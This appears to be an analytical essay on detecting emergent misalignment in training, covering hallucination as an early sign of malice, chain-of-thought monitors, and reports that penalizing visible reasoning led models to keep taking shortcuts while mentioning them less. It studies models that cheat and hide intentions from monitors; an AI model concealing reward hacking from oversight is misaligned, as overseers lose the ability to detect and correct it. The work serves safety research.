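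Answer length could distort an internal monitor's results in the same way. If bad answers are systematically shorter than good ones, a feature that responds to short answers will separate misaligned from aligned models perfectly without detecting harm. Vetter and colleagues compared harmful with harmless fine-tuning, which removes the effects of subject matter but removes the effect of length only if both sets of answers are equally long.

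### Hallucination before malice

An early warning could also be behavioral, if one bad behavior appears before a worse one. *Emergent Misalignment* (Park, Chauhan and Liu, 2026), a set of workshop slides, describes six fine-tuning runs with Qwen2.5-7B. The data were medical or mathematical, each in a normal, a mildly misaligned and a strongly misaligned version. The researchers saved a checkpoint every two steps and had another language model score its answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (invented facts) and "evil" (an active wish to harm or manipulate people).

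Unlike the GPT-4o mixtures, these runs show how many training steps passed between the warning sign and the malicious answers. With misaligned medical data, hallucination rose sharply from step 2, and malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16, within the first 4% of training. By step 20, the malice score had reached 31 with the mild data and 47 with the strong data. It stayed near zero with normal data.

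Park and colleagues put the lead at 18 to 22 checkpoints, but this doesn't match the onsets they give.

| Event | Training step | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rises | 2 | 1 |
| Malice begins | 14 to 16 | 7 to 8 |
| Where a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints would put the start of malice | 38 to 46 | 19 to 23 |

Measured by onset, the lead is 6 to 7 checkpoints, or 12 to 14 steps. The larger number may come from comparing peaks, since hallucination peaked between checkpoints 10 and 30 and malice between 15 and 40. A peak would be far less useful as a warning, because nobody can recognize it until the score starts to fall, and malice was already well established by checkpoint 10.

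Twelve steps would still be enough for an automatic system to pause a run, if it could score each checkpoint before training moved on. Whether it should pause is harder to decide. With the mathematical data, hallucination scores rose above 60, but malice stayed below 0.75, so as a warning of malice the signal would have been a false alarm. (The slides also give an onset for malice in mathematics, at steps 160 to 186. Since the score never reached 0.75 out of 100, the threshold for onset must have been very low.)

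Park and colleagues suggest that hallucination comes first because it is easier to learn. The model has seen many false statements in pretraining, and safety training only suppresses them, whereas becoming malicious requires undoing much stronger training. That may be right, but bad medical answers are themselves full of false claims, so a rise in hallucination may mostly show that the model has begun to learn its fine-tuning data. Malice is the behavior that generalizes beyond that data. On this reading, we would expect hallucination to come first, and to rise in mathematics even though the training there doesn't generalize.

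Either way, there is now a behavioral alternative to an internal signal, and it needs only a few hundred graded answers per checkpoint. The toxic persona feature would justify the use of a sparse autoencoder if it rose before step 2 in a run like this one, or if it stayed low in the mathematical runs where hallucination gave a false alarm. The second may be easier to achieve, because there is hardly any training before step 2.

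### When training removes the warning instead of the problem

Developers may also find warning signs in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. After Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for incorrect answers, its reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that GPT-4o, a weaker model, could catch o3-mini cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning, and that this could work far better than looking only at o3-mini's actions and answers.

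A developer with such a detector could penalize the model whenever the detector responds. *CoT Monitoring* reports that this helps when the training pressure is light. Under stronger pressure, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the paper in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, models learn to hide their intentions. He concludes that developers should train only on the final result and never on the signal they use to detect misbehavior.

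A small calculation shows why the signal can fail while the behavior continues. Suppose a model's tendency to cheat is a + b, where a is the part that the detector can see and b is the part that it can't. The scoring rewards cheating, so training pushes a + b toward 1. A penalty on the visible part makes the total loss

(a + b − 1)² + λa²

Without the penalty, any a and b that add up to 1 are equally good, including a = 1 and b = 0. With any positive λ, the only zero-loss solution is a = 0 and b = 1, where the model cheats as much as before but the detector reads zero.

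In October 2026, Google reported that in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite this case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

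| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, from related terms in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who had tracked only the reasoning would have thought the problem was more than half solved, when it had got worse. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but apparently used far fewer of the words a simple search would look for.

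In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the decline. But this is only one small run, and *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's. It warns that they can give a misleading picture of a model's alignment, because bad behavior may go unseen or look unintentional. If developers then use the model's reasoning to start training the next model, the tendency to hide bad behavior could carry over. The post adds that Anthropic does not rely much on written reasoning for the claims in its risk report, which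 limits the damage.

Written reasoning is an output, so it counts as a behavioral measure under the definitions used for the other cases. There is good reason to expect the same problem with internal measures. Wang and colleagues found ten features that could make GPT-4o misaligned, and Vetter and colleagues found several in each of their models. If a developer penalized only the toxic persona feature, training on bad data could still make the model misaligned through the others. Vetter and colleagues mention a proposed defense that removes chosen concepts from the model during fine-tuning. This may work, but those concepts would then be of little use as warning signs.

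Stopping a run and fixing the data is safer, because the model never receives a gradient from the signal, but it still selects somewhat for harmful models that the signal misses. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models, 100 of them have a harmful disposition, and the signal catches 90 of the 100 with no false alarms. Discarding those 90 leaves 910 models, of which 10 are harmful. The harmful share falls from 10% to 1.1%, but the signal can't help find the remaining 10.
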